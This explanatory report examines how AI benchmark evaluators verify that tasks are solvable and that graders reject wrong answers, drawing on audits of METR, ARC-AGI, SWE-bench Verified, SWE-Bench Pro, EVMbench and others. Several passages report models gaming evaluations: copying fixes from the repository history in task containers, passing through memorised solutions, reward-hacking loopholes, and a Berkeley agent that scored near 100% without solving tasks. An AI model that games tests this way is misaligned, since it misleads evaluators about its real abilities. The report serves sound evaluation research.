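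Kwa and colleagues left failed attempts out of their time estimates. Many people seemed to fail for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as getting bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up and start another task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* makes a similar criticism and adds that METR mostly cut people off at eight hours.

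Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Failed human attempts may be the most useful ones for checking whether a task can be solved, because they can reveal faults such as a missing file. METR used failures this way for its shortest tasks, which take a person seconds. Three or four people tried each task, and METR dropped any that more than one person failed, which cut the set from 71 tasks to 66.

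Kwa and colleagues report that people completed every task in the study at least once, and take this as confirmation that all the tasks were possible with the instructions provided. The study excludes many of these completions from its timing data because they came from METR's own staff or used a different method, and 21 tasks have only an estimated time. Staff may know things about a task that the instructions omit.

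A task can have faults even if people have completed it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision of a suite of 170 tasks, all of which people had completed. The revision removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because of a confusing description, an easy opportunity for reward hacking or an error in the scoring code. Up to a third of the tasks therefore needed repair or removal.

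METR doesn't attribute these discoveries to the human attempts, and an honest attempt would be unlikely to reveal a loophole. METR staff did find a milder problem when they watched 50 recordings of human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25–75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Every task solved, but not by every person

The ARC Prize Foundation tests its puzzles on members of the public. In ARC-AGI-2, a person studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with 407 people, who received $115–150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. Between two and ten people tried each task in the final suite, and at least two solved it.

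Individual attempts often failed. People solved 62% of the test grids they tried, a figure that counts some grids from tasks the foundation later discarded. Chollet and colleagues also report success rates of 66% across all attempts and 75% averaged by task. None of these is exactly a typical person's score on the suite, because each person saw only some of the tasks.

A success rate of around 60% is compatible with every task having been solved, because different people fail different tasks. In this invented example, five people try the same five tasks:

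| Person | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 60% |
| B | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 60% |
| C | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 60% |
| D | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | 60% |
| E | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | 60% |

Three of the five people solved each task, but each person solved only three of the five tasks. As a group they solved every task, which shows that all the tasks can be solved, but their individual scores of 60% are the fairer comparison for a single model. A model that passed four tasks would score higher than any of the five people and still fail a task that three of them had solved.

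For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had ten people try each game and considered it for the suite only if at least two completed every level. If each person has a probability *p* of completing a game, the chance that the game qualifies is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹

A game that 60% of people can complete has a 99.8% chance of passing, and one that only 20% can complete still has a 62% chance. Wins by two strangers without instructions are therefore strong evidence that a game is winnable, but weaker evidence that it is "easy for humans", the foundation's description of this threshold, although six or more people completed many of the games. The rule would also reject the harder game 38% of the time even if nothing was wrong with it.

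Developers revised the games that fell short. Staff identified the levels where players dropped out and watched replays to see where they got stuck, which often pointed to unclear rules or an unintended jump in difficulty. By the end, 486 people had made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the final suite has 135.

The foundation excluded sessions from a few participants who rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones, apparently to collect more $5 bonuses. METR's bonuses had a similar side effect. When people earn more by quitting a hard task and moving on, their failures probably make tasks look harder than they are.

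People and models also faced different limits. People had up to 30 minutes per game, while the foundation stops a model on any level where it has used five times as many moves as the median person. A model that would have finished the level with more moves therefore gets zero for it. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because it scores each level by squaring the ratio of human moves to model moves, so a model that needed five times as many would get only (1/5)² = 4%.

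### When a task takes days or weeks

The foundation could afford to test ten people per game because the median attempt took only 7.4 minutes. Even so, if each of the 486 participants completed one session, the session fees alone came to at least $55,000, or about $400 for each game in the final suite. A month-long task takes about 167 working hours, so ten attempts at it would take 1,670 hours, about two-thirds of the total for all human attempts in METR's first time-horizon study.

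In January 2026, METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, compared with 6 of 14 in the previous version, and had estimated times for the other 26. People may have completed some of those 26, because METR sometimes uses the time from a quality assurance test when it has no proper baseline, but its announcement doesn't give a number.

Time estimates can be unreliable even for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the experts who estimated repair times for SWE-bench Verified underestimated how long METR's contractors needed for the easiest repairs.

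METR's next major update appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 5 in 31 figure therefore applies only to the January suite.

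For tasks that are too long to test in full, METR's guidance allows a shortened check. The tester reads the instruction, explores the container, notes anything confusing or missing, and describes how to approach the problem. The task's author can give hints or partial solutions to save time. The tester also estimates how long the whole task would take. This check should catch a missing file or an unclear requirement at the start, but could easily miss a fault that appears only after two weeks of work.

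Saved progress could help evaluators check that a long task can be solved. METR asks testers on programming tasks to save their work often so that agents can later start partway through. Several people could use saved work in the same way to test separate stages of a long task. If they all succeeded, each stage would be solvable from the saved state before it, though an agent that took a different route might still get stuck.

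Evaluators can also build tasks from work that someone has already done. METR doesn't require a full test for a task based on, for example, a homework assignment that the task's author once completed. The author still has to start the task in its container and submit several solutions, because the packaged version can lack the right files or a working grader even when the original problem has a solution.

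Evaluators can also base the pass mark on human scores, as METR does for RE-Bench. People had eight hours to get the best result they could, and the pass mark is the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. Someone in that group must have matched or beaten the average, so the mark can be reached, at least with the tools those people had, which included AI assistants.

Evaluators can't know that a task is solvable if it is beyond present human ability. Software can check a proposed proof of an unproved conjecture, but evaluators don't know whether a proof exists until a person or a program finds one. On open-ended tasks, judges may also be applying a standard that nobody could meet. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the designs useful. That result shows a weakness in the models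 only if people do better under the same conditions, ideally with judges who don't know which designs came from people.

When no one has shown that some tasks can be solved, an evaluator can still report how much those tasks could change the score. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, and 20 of its failures are on tasks that no reference solution, person or model has passed. Its score is 50% if those 20 tasks are sound and 62.5% (50 of 80) if they are all broken. In a safety test, the cautious choice is to act on the higher figure until someone shows that the tasks can be solved.

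## Why did coding benchmarks checked by experts fail later audits?

Software developers checked every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, but later audits still found many of them faulty. SWE-bench, the suite it was drawn from, has 2,294 tasks based on reports of bugs or missing features in 12 Python projects. For each task, someone had already changed the code and written tests for the change. Some of these tests fail before the change and pass after it, while others pass both times and check that the change broke nothing else. The agent gets the report and the code but not the tests, and its solution has to pass all of them. The change that the project accepted is the reference solution.

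### The 2024 annotation

OpenAI suspected that some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible. In one, a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings, but the tests require the function to give a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them reviewed each task and rated two problems from 0 to 3: a report too vague for the task to be fair, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three rated either problem 2 or 3, or noted another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers had flagged 38.3% for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests, with many tasks flagged for both. OpenAI then worked with SWE-bench's authors to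 choose the final 500 from the remaining tasks.

GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original suite to 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected from removing impossible tasks, so easier tasks alone don't explain the increase. OpenAI thought the filter had probably been too strict.

Both questions were about correct solutions that fail. A developer who noticed that a wrong solution could pass could report it only in a free-text box. Tasks rated 1, meaning a minor problem, also stayed in the benchmark.

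### Wrong fixes that passed

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for tests too weak to reject a wrong fix, an error that the two questions had left out. They collected agents' fixes from the public leaderboard that had passed the original tests. They then had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task and ran them on both the agent's fix and the accepted one. If the two fixes behaved differently, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak. For example, one SWE-bench task involves a curve-fitting function that must handle missing data in either of its two inputs. The original test only covers missing data in both inputs at once, so a fix that crashes when only one has missing data still passes.

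An audit using tests written by GPT-4o found that the original tests were too weak in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 5.2%. Agents had submitted 584 fixes that passed the original tests for those tasks, and 92 of them were wrong. The real share of weak tasks is probably higher, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed (81.6% of the set) and misses any weakness that GPT-4o's tests don't cover.

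The evaluation harness also had a fault. It reads test results from a text log, and when an entry ran over two lines, it could record a line of description as the test's name. As a result, 271 of the 500 tasks had errors in their lists of tests, and 79 wrong fixes had passed. The developers' review in 2024 would not have exposed this fault, because they judged the reports and tests rather than the software that reads the results.

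Correcting the tests and the harness together cancelled 169 passes among 45 agents. Each agent lost fewer than four passes on average, or about 0.75 percentage points, but 11 of the 45 leaderboard positions changed because neighbouring agents had such close scores. For example, Amazon's agent had led with 55.0% and lost seven passes, while devlo's had followed with 54.2% and lost three, which left both on 53.6%. Yu and colleagues report only the combined effect on the rankings, so it isn't clear how many positions changed because of weak tests alone.

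### Correct fixes that failed

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were holding it back, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks:

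| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the report doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails before any test runs. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the accepted change fixed three problems. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

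The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, but that figure assumes that the other 362 tasks, which this audit didn't check, are all sound. Tasks with weak tests are especially likely to be among those 362, because a model passes them easily. Applying the 59.4% to all 500 tasks would give 297 faulty ones, which is almost certainly too many. OpenAI picked the 138 because o3 struggled with them, so they probably contain far more unfair tests than the rest.

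If the tests for all 82 tasks rejected every correct solution, an agent that solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. But models passed some tasks with unfair tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called edit_only, which the task description doesn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew of this setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the accepted fix or the exact wording of the description. On a task with an unfair test, a model that has seen the accepted fix therefore has an advantage over one that has to rely on skill alone.

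OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer suite, SWE-Bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, developed by the data company Scale AI, also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. Each task includes a list of requirements, with details of the accepted implementation, intended to prevent unfair tests. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

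OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automated filter examined each task's instruction, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the suite. The other review, in which five software engineers looked at each flagged task, found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's headline figure of about 30% lies between the two.

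The faults fell into four types:

- tests that are too strict and enforce details the instruction doesn't give
- instructions that leave out something the tests require and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer
- tests that cover too little, so that an incomplete solution passes
- instructions that point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests

In a task from the OpenLibrary project, the agent has to write out entries in a table of contents. The instruction specifies the spacing and gives an example line that starts with one space. The hidden test requires two spaces, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will fail. Most readers comparing the two lines would overlook the difference.

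OpenAI also reports 74% agreement between the two reviews on the type of fault, which The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes more broadly as the share of cases on which both sides agreed. The figure doesn't measure agreement on whether a task was broken at all, but the reviews' totals set limits on that. One review judged 200 of the 286 flagged tasks broken and the other 249, so they must have agreed that at least 163 were broken (200 + 249 − 286), or 22% of the suite. Counting tasks both judged sound as well, the reviews agreed on between 57% and 83% of the flagged tasks.

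OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. If "flagged" means the agents' 200, the engineers probably confirmed all of them and added 49. If it means all 286, OpenAI must have used a stricter rule, which it doesn't explain, to arrive at 249. Either way, a team that removed only the 200 would keep at least 49 tasks that the engineers considered broken. The engineers and agents differed most over tests that cover too little, which the engineers labeled the main problem in 9.4% of the suite and the agents in 4.1%.

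A model can pass some of the tasks that the engineers considered broken. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but only 482 tasks were not among the 249 the engineers considered broken, so it must have passed at least 105 of those 249. Weak tests were the main complaint for about 69 tasks, so they can't explain all of these passes. On the others, the model may have guessed what the tests checked for, remembered the accepted fix, or found it in the environment.

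### What the filter may have missed

Neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. If a tenth of them are broken, the engineers' figure rises from 34% to about 40% of the suite. The fault that the filter is most likely to have missed is tests that cover too little, because it relied partly on traces of failed attempts, and a task that accepts incomplete work produces fewer of those. OpenAI could have estimated the maximum share of broken tasks that the filter missed by having the engineers review a random sample of the tasks it passed. By the calculation used earlier for transcripts, if the engineers had reviewed 59 tasks and correctly found them all sound, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rest were broken.

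Several outsiders have audited SWE-Bench Pro, but none of them repeated OpenAI's procedure or compared verdicts with it task by task. The day after OpenAI recommended the suite in February, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, warned against switching to it. It reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude, and named lenient tests as the most common problem. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the accepted change wrongly made an "is not one of" comparison behave like "is one of", and the tests expect that behavior, so a correct solution fails.

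A commenter on the post had audited the whole suite and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, mostly because of unclear instructions or tests that were too narrow. This is lower than OpenAI's 30%, but OpenAI's figure includes tasks that are too easy. Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, published its own audit in May. According to Goargula AI News (2026), a news aggregator, Datacurve found that the graders accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones in the samples it reviewed. These rates can't simply be the suite's *s* and *u* from the formula for score errors, because with *u* at 0.24 even a perfect agent would score only 76%, and models had reached 80.3% by July. Either the samples were unusual, or models were passing by other means.

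The outside audits support OpenAI's main conclusion that a large share of the tasks are faulty, though they disagree on how large. Neither The Decoder nor OpenAI reports Scale AI's view of that conclusion. The LessWrong commenter had also reported the problems to the suite's code repository and received no reply. SWE-bench's authors, by contrast, had helped make the 2024 selection.

### Why Artificial Analysis dropped the suite

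Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit and for a different reason. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the solution from a project's version history. Every container included that history, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. SWE-bench Verified had the same leak. The Center for AI Safety patched its own copy of SWE-Bench Pro, but warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that official copies may still be open to the same exploits.

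Artificial Analysis put DeepSWE in the suite's place, and the ranking changed:

| Agent and model | Score after the change |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 77 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 76 (65 before) |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 73 |

Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, version 1.5 of the index weights three tests equally. If the same weighting applied in June, replacing the 31 with a 64 would add 33 ÷ 3 = 11 points, which matches Codex's rise from 65 to 76. That one change would then have been enough to put Codex ahead of Opus 4.8.

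This doesn't show how much copying had distorted the old ranking, because DeepSWE also contains different tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes it as 113 problems in five programming languages, vetted by human experts. The replacement therefore also relied on expert review, and it came from the company whose audit had criticised SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSWE didn't stay in the index long either, and had been removed by version 2.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

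### A case from smart-contract security

Specialists can also dispute whether a benchmark's answers are correct. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that Paradigm's experts did quality control and that the developers tried to cheat the graders and ran automated audits of the tasks. Yukseloglu's *EVMbench* (2026) adds that every task has an answer key to verify that it can be solved.

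Two weeks later the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) published a review of part of the dataset. The company focused on audits dated after August 2025, because models were less likely to have seen them in training, and concluded that four flaws listed as severe can't be exploited. In one, an attacker supposedly drains a deposit by making a subtraction go below zero, which wraps the result round to a huge number. Early versions of the programming language Solidity allowed this, but the contract uses version 0.8.20 or later, which cancels the transaction instead. In another, an attacker supposedly gets two refunds by cancelling the same order twice. The second attempt would fail, because the first erases the owner's address and the contract doesn't allow an order without one to be cancelled.

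In tasks that ask an agent to find flaws, EVMbench compares the agent's list with the flaws in the dataset. An agent therefore gains credit for repeating these four mistaken entries and loses it for correctly leaving them out. Four entries out of 120 are worth 3.3 percentage points if all count equally. OpenZeppelin argues that this is enough to reorder a leaderboard, but it didn't rescore any agents. It also doesn't say how many entries it reviewed, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

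OpenZeppelin blames the uneven quality of public security data, especially findings from auditing competitions. But all four disputed entries concern Tempo, a payments blockchain, and OpenAI states that the Tempo scenarios came from that project's own security audits, so the problem isn't limited to competition data. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest because it was preparing its own AI security products, but its objections cite specific lines of logic that any specialist can check, and a working exploit would refute those objections. OpenAI now lists 117 flaws on its page, down from the 120 OpenZeppelin counted, and doesn't explain the change there.

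### Why reviewers missed the faults

The developers who screened SWE-bench in 2024 may have done their job well. When two thirds of the original tasks are faulty, a review can catch nearly all the faulty ones and still leave one in six of the remaining tasks faulty. If all of the roughly 1,160 tasks the developers removed were faulty, and 16.4% of the 540 or so that remained were too, they caught about 93% of the faulty tasks. The true rate was lower, since OpenAI accepts that they removed some sound tasks and the later audit won't have found every fault.

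The reports and tests are poor benchmark material because nobody wrote them as an exam. Developers wrote each report for colleagues who could ask questions, and the discussion that followed often settled what the change should do. They wrote the tests to confirm one change they had in front of them. A test that calls `get_annotation` by name does this well because the function exists in the accepted version, but it becomes unfair when a benchmark uses it to judge other solutions, which may not have a function with that name.

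Knowing the accepted solution also makes such a test look reasonable. A reviewer who has read the tests knows which name they use, and has to imagine how a competent engineer would solve the problem without knowing it. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro faced the same difficulty, because they saw the instruction, the tests and the accepted fix before forming a judgement. OpenAI doesn't report whether the 2024 annotators saw the accepted fixes, though they did have to judge the tests. None of these audits compared reviewers who knew the solution with reviewers who didn't, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. One way to test it would be to have engineers write their own solution before opening the tests.

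Judging whether tests are too weak is harder still. Yu and colleagues argue that even experienced engineers struggle to tell whether a set of tests is complete, because they have to think of wrong solutions that would pass. Feeding wrong solutions to the grader is a more direct check than reading it.

Better models gave later auditors evidence that the first reviewers didn't have. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks in 2024, so the 82 tasks later found faulty made up at most a quarter of its failures. They made up 59% of the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with. The failed attempts were also more useful, because many contained working solutions that the test writers hadn't foreseen. On the sympy task, models often made the repair they were asked for but failed the tests for two other repairs.

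This evidence weakens once models have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, including the one that required edit_only, so an auditor who checked only the tasks it failed would have skipped all 31.

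## How do evaluators know that a wrong answer fails?

A reference solution shows that a grader accepts one correct answer. To find out whether the grader also rejects wrong answers, evaluators have to test it on some, which they can do before scoring any model.

### Which wrong answers to try

The easiest test is to run an agent that does nothing, which would have exposed τ-bench's largest fault before release. Random answers show what score chance alone produces, such as 25% on questions with four options. An answer that lists every possibility exposes graders that only search for the right phrase.

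A more demanding test is to remove one part of a correct solution, which shows whether the grader checks that part. Evaluators can also submit a near-miss, which is complete but slightly wrong, like a booking for the right flight on the wrong date. The most demanding test is to instruct an agent to pass without doing the task and see whether it succeeds.

In an invented version of the web-server task, the script must print the percentage of requests that failed (status code 400 or higher), excluding requests from the company's own monitoring program. The log contains 10,000 requests, of which 320 failed. The monitoring program sent 40 of these requests, one of which failed, so the correct answer is 319 / 9,960, or 3.20%. The grader runs the script on this log and accepts any answer from 3.1 to 3.3.

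| Answer given to the grader | Prints | Verdict | Prints for a second log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct script | 3.20 | Pass | 5.00 | Pass |
| Nothing | – | Fail | – | Fail |
| A random number | 47 | Fail | 47 | Fail |
| Script without the monitoring rule | 3.20 | **Pass** | 3.00 | Fail |
| Script that counts only codes above 400 | 2.95 | Fail | 4.50 | Fail |
| Script that always prints 3.2 | 3.20 | **Pass** | 3.20 | Fail |

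The grader rejects the do-nothing agent but accepts a script that omits a whole requirement, because the monitoring program made too few requests to affect the result. Adding a second log, hidden from the agent, with 4,000 monitoring requests, none of which failed, fixes this. The original grader did catch the near-miss, so the tests are only approximately ordered from weak to strong, and it is worth running all of them.

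Evaluators also need to test the grader on some correct answers that differ from the reference solution, because a grader that rejects everything would pass any test made up only of wrong answers.

### Damaging correct solutions on purpose

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the graders of several published suites this way. Their main aim was to have AI agents write new graders, and they needed trustworthy existing graders for comparison.

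When a reference solution is a list of actions, evaluators remove an action or slightly change a value to create a near-miss. They add a harmless step, such as an extra look-up, to create a second correct solution. When the reference solution is a script, they stop it early or damage its output, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1 or cutting off the last tenth of a file.

Damaging a correct solution doesn't always make it wrong. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. Fifteen had the same effect as the original, often because the missing line only printed a message, and the researchers judged the other 29 by hand. They found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement and 10 did not. Counting all 44 as faults in the tests would have overstated the problem more than fourfold.

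For each fault in this table, the real grader gave the wrong verdict on an actual answer:

| Suite | Tasks examined | Tasks with a confirmed fault | What the grader got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 | Accepted a near-miss, or no action at all |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 | Accepted the reference solution with one block of changes removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | Accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one |
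| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 | Accepted a damaged result |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | Accepted a damaged result |

Zhang and colleagues say the 57 tasks in τ²-bench lack "full power". A grader has full power on a task if it accepts the reference solution and two harmless variations of it, and rejects the do-nothing agent and every near-miss. A task that lacks full power therefore has at least one wrong answer that could pass, even if no agent has ever given it.

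On 33 of the 57 tasks, the grader rejects the do-nothing agent but catches only 53% of near-misses on average, so an agent that skips one necessary step has a roughly even chance of passing. On the other 24, all from the airline part, the correct response leaves the database unchanged, so a do-nothing agent passes the database comparison. On 23 of these, nothing else counts towards the score, so the agent gets full marks. An agent that makes a change it shouldn't still fails these tasks, as in the original τ-bench.

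The Terminal-Bench count looks low partly because half of the 66 tasks weren't properly tested. In the researchers' setup, 22 reference solutions failed their own tests, 10 produced no verdict and one environment didn't build. The 6 faulty tasks were therefore 18% of the 33 properly tested. The researchers also used generic damage to create the wrong answers, and answers designed around a particular grader's code would probably have exposed more faulty tasks.

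For Agents' Last Exam, a suite of professional tasks, an AI agent read the code, about 43,000 lines, and reported 723 suspected faults. A second AI agent tried to refute them, and 158 survived. The researchers then ran counterexamples for 70 of these, which confirmed 36 faults and refuted 2. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks in their setup. The confirmed faults affect 27 tasks, or 62 if we include faults that survived the second agent's review but weren't confirmed by running them. One grader compares five totals without checking which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to an answer that assigns them all to "unknown customer".

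DeepSWE's result is more surprising, because Zhang and colleagues consider its hand-written graders the strongest they examined. They count any solution with a block of changes removed as incomplete, which may overstate the problem a little, since a block could contain only documentation. When they removed single lines instead, solutions to 50 tasks still got full marks, but for at least 18 of those tasks the missing line was a comment or documentation.

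SWE-bench Verified did well on the same kind of check. On 138 of the 140 tasks examined, its tests rejected both an empty solution and, where the researchers could build one, the reference solution with one line missing. The verdicts on the other two varied between runs. Yet Yu and colleagues had found 26 tasks in the full suite with tests that accept wrong fixes. Agents' mistakes tend to be less obvious than a missing line, which often breaks a program outright and makes almost any test fail.

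Replacing weak graders with automatically written ones would create the opposite problem of rejecting correct answers. On Terminal-Bench, the graders that Zhang and colleagues' system wrote accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

### Rechecking attempts that passed

Once models have attempted a suite, evaluators can test the grader on real answers. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that re-examines passing attempts on coding benchmarks. An AI agent breaks the instruction into requirements, looks for any that the attempt seems to miss, and writes a test for each. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second AI agent then checks that the instruction asks for the tested behaviour. If any test survives, the attempt counts as refuted.

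| Suite | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

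The total mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refuted attempts. In the other four suites combined, the share is 18.6% (305 of 1,639).

One refuted attempt was at a SWE-bench Pro task about a library website where users keep notes on books. When the site moves notes to another record, some may conflict with notes already there, and the software has to report how many. The official test contains exactly one conflict, so the model's code passed even though it always reported one. It failed three new tests. One varies the number of conflicts, another adds a note that can move without a conflict, and the third checks that a related function doesn't delete conflicting notes. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the model intended to cheat, and they acknowledge that the instruction was partly open to interpretation.

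Running a test can prove that an attempt behaves differently from the reference solution, but the system relies on an AI agent's reading of the instruction to decide whether the reference solution's behaviour was required. In one DeepSWE task, the instruction didn't make clear what a setting should mean when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 passing attempts used one reasonable meaning, and the reference solution used another. The system treats the instruction as at fault when it doesn't state a requirement and most models skip that requirement. This rule can excuse real mistakes, because models may skip a clear requirement if they expect no test for it.

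Yao and colleagues also tried a reduced version of the method, which examines a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On the three suites where they tried both versions, the full one refuted 1,265 attempts and the reduced one 1,863, but only about 916 attempts were refuted by both, which suggests that the totals are uncertain. They attribute the difference mainly to unclear instructions, which affected 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The 34.4% is therefore better evidence that many passes are questionable than of how many are wrong.

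The system also doesn't recheck failures, so its corrections can only lower pass rates. On SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI's reviewers found many tests that reject correct solutions, the true rate could be higher than 36.4%.

The experiment also shows that evaluators miss many wrong answers if they write tests before seeing any attempts. Tests written from the task alone caught 13.4% of the attempts that the full version refuted. Adding tests based on a few real attempts raised that share to 72.4%.

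### Tools that report actions they never performed

A grader can reject every wrong answer in these tests and still rely on false evidence. This happens if a tool returns a success message to the agent for an action that wasn't carried out, and the grader treats that message as proof.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, which found the seven tool defects mentioned earlier, audited 34 tools in four suites. It turned each tool's description into a list of conditions that software can check, called an executable contract. A program then ran the tool in a fresh environment and compared the stored data before and after. For example, if the description says that a phone line must be active before a customer can buy more data for it, the program tries to buy data for a suspended line and checks that the tool returns an error.

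The clearest case is MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent sends a change to a record, the evaluation harness replies that the request was "executed successfully" but stores nothing. The paper describes this deliberate simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader looks for the success message and checks the content of the request, but it doesn't read the record back in any of the 150 tasks that involve a change.

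MedAgentBench's published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.33%, therefore measure whether models wrote the right request. The grader still fails a badly written request, so testing it with wrong answers would not reveal the problem. An agent that checked its own work would find its change missing and might send the request again.

In AgentDojo, a security test suite, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change something don't fully work as described. One tool, which updates scheduled payments, can't turn off a payment's "recurring" setting but reports success anyway.

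The contract program found few of these problems. The eight in the main audit were seven tool defects and MedAgentBench's grader. People found seven of the eight by reading code, and a simple code search found the other. The program then reproduced most of them, and every confirmed finding also rests on a reading of the source code. The program later found one defect in AgentDojo that nobody had suspected. In a test with planted defects, it caught 11 of the 44 on which it reached a verdict, so a clean result from it is weak evidence that there are no defects.

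The effect on scores is also unclear. In τ²-bench, the tool that adds data to a phone line works on suspended lines, contrary to its description. The audit constructed 1,120 attempts that use it this way. The grader passed all of them before the tool was repaired and failed all of them afterward. But none of the suite's reference solutions uses the tool on a suspended line, and the audit didn't measure how often agents do. The audit's findings were reported to the maintainers of three of the four suites in September 2026. The fourth, MM-ToolSandbox, doesn't accept outside reports.

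### Full marks without solving a task

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the agent scored 100% on six of eight well-known suites (though the article elsewhere gives one of the six as "roughly 100 percent"), about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The team blamed these scores on poor separation between the agent and the software that grades it.

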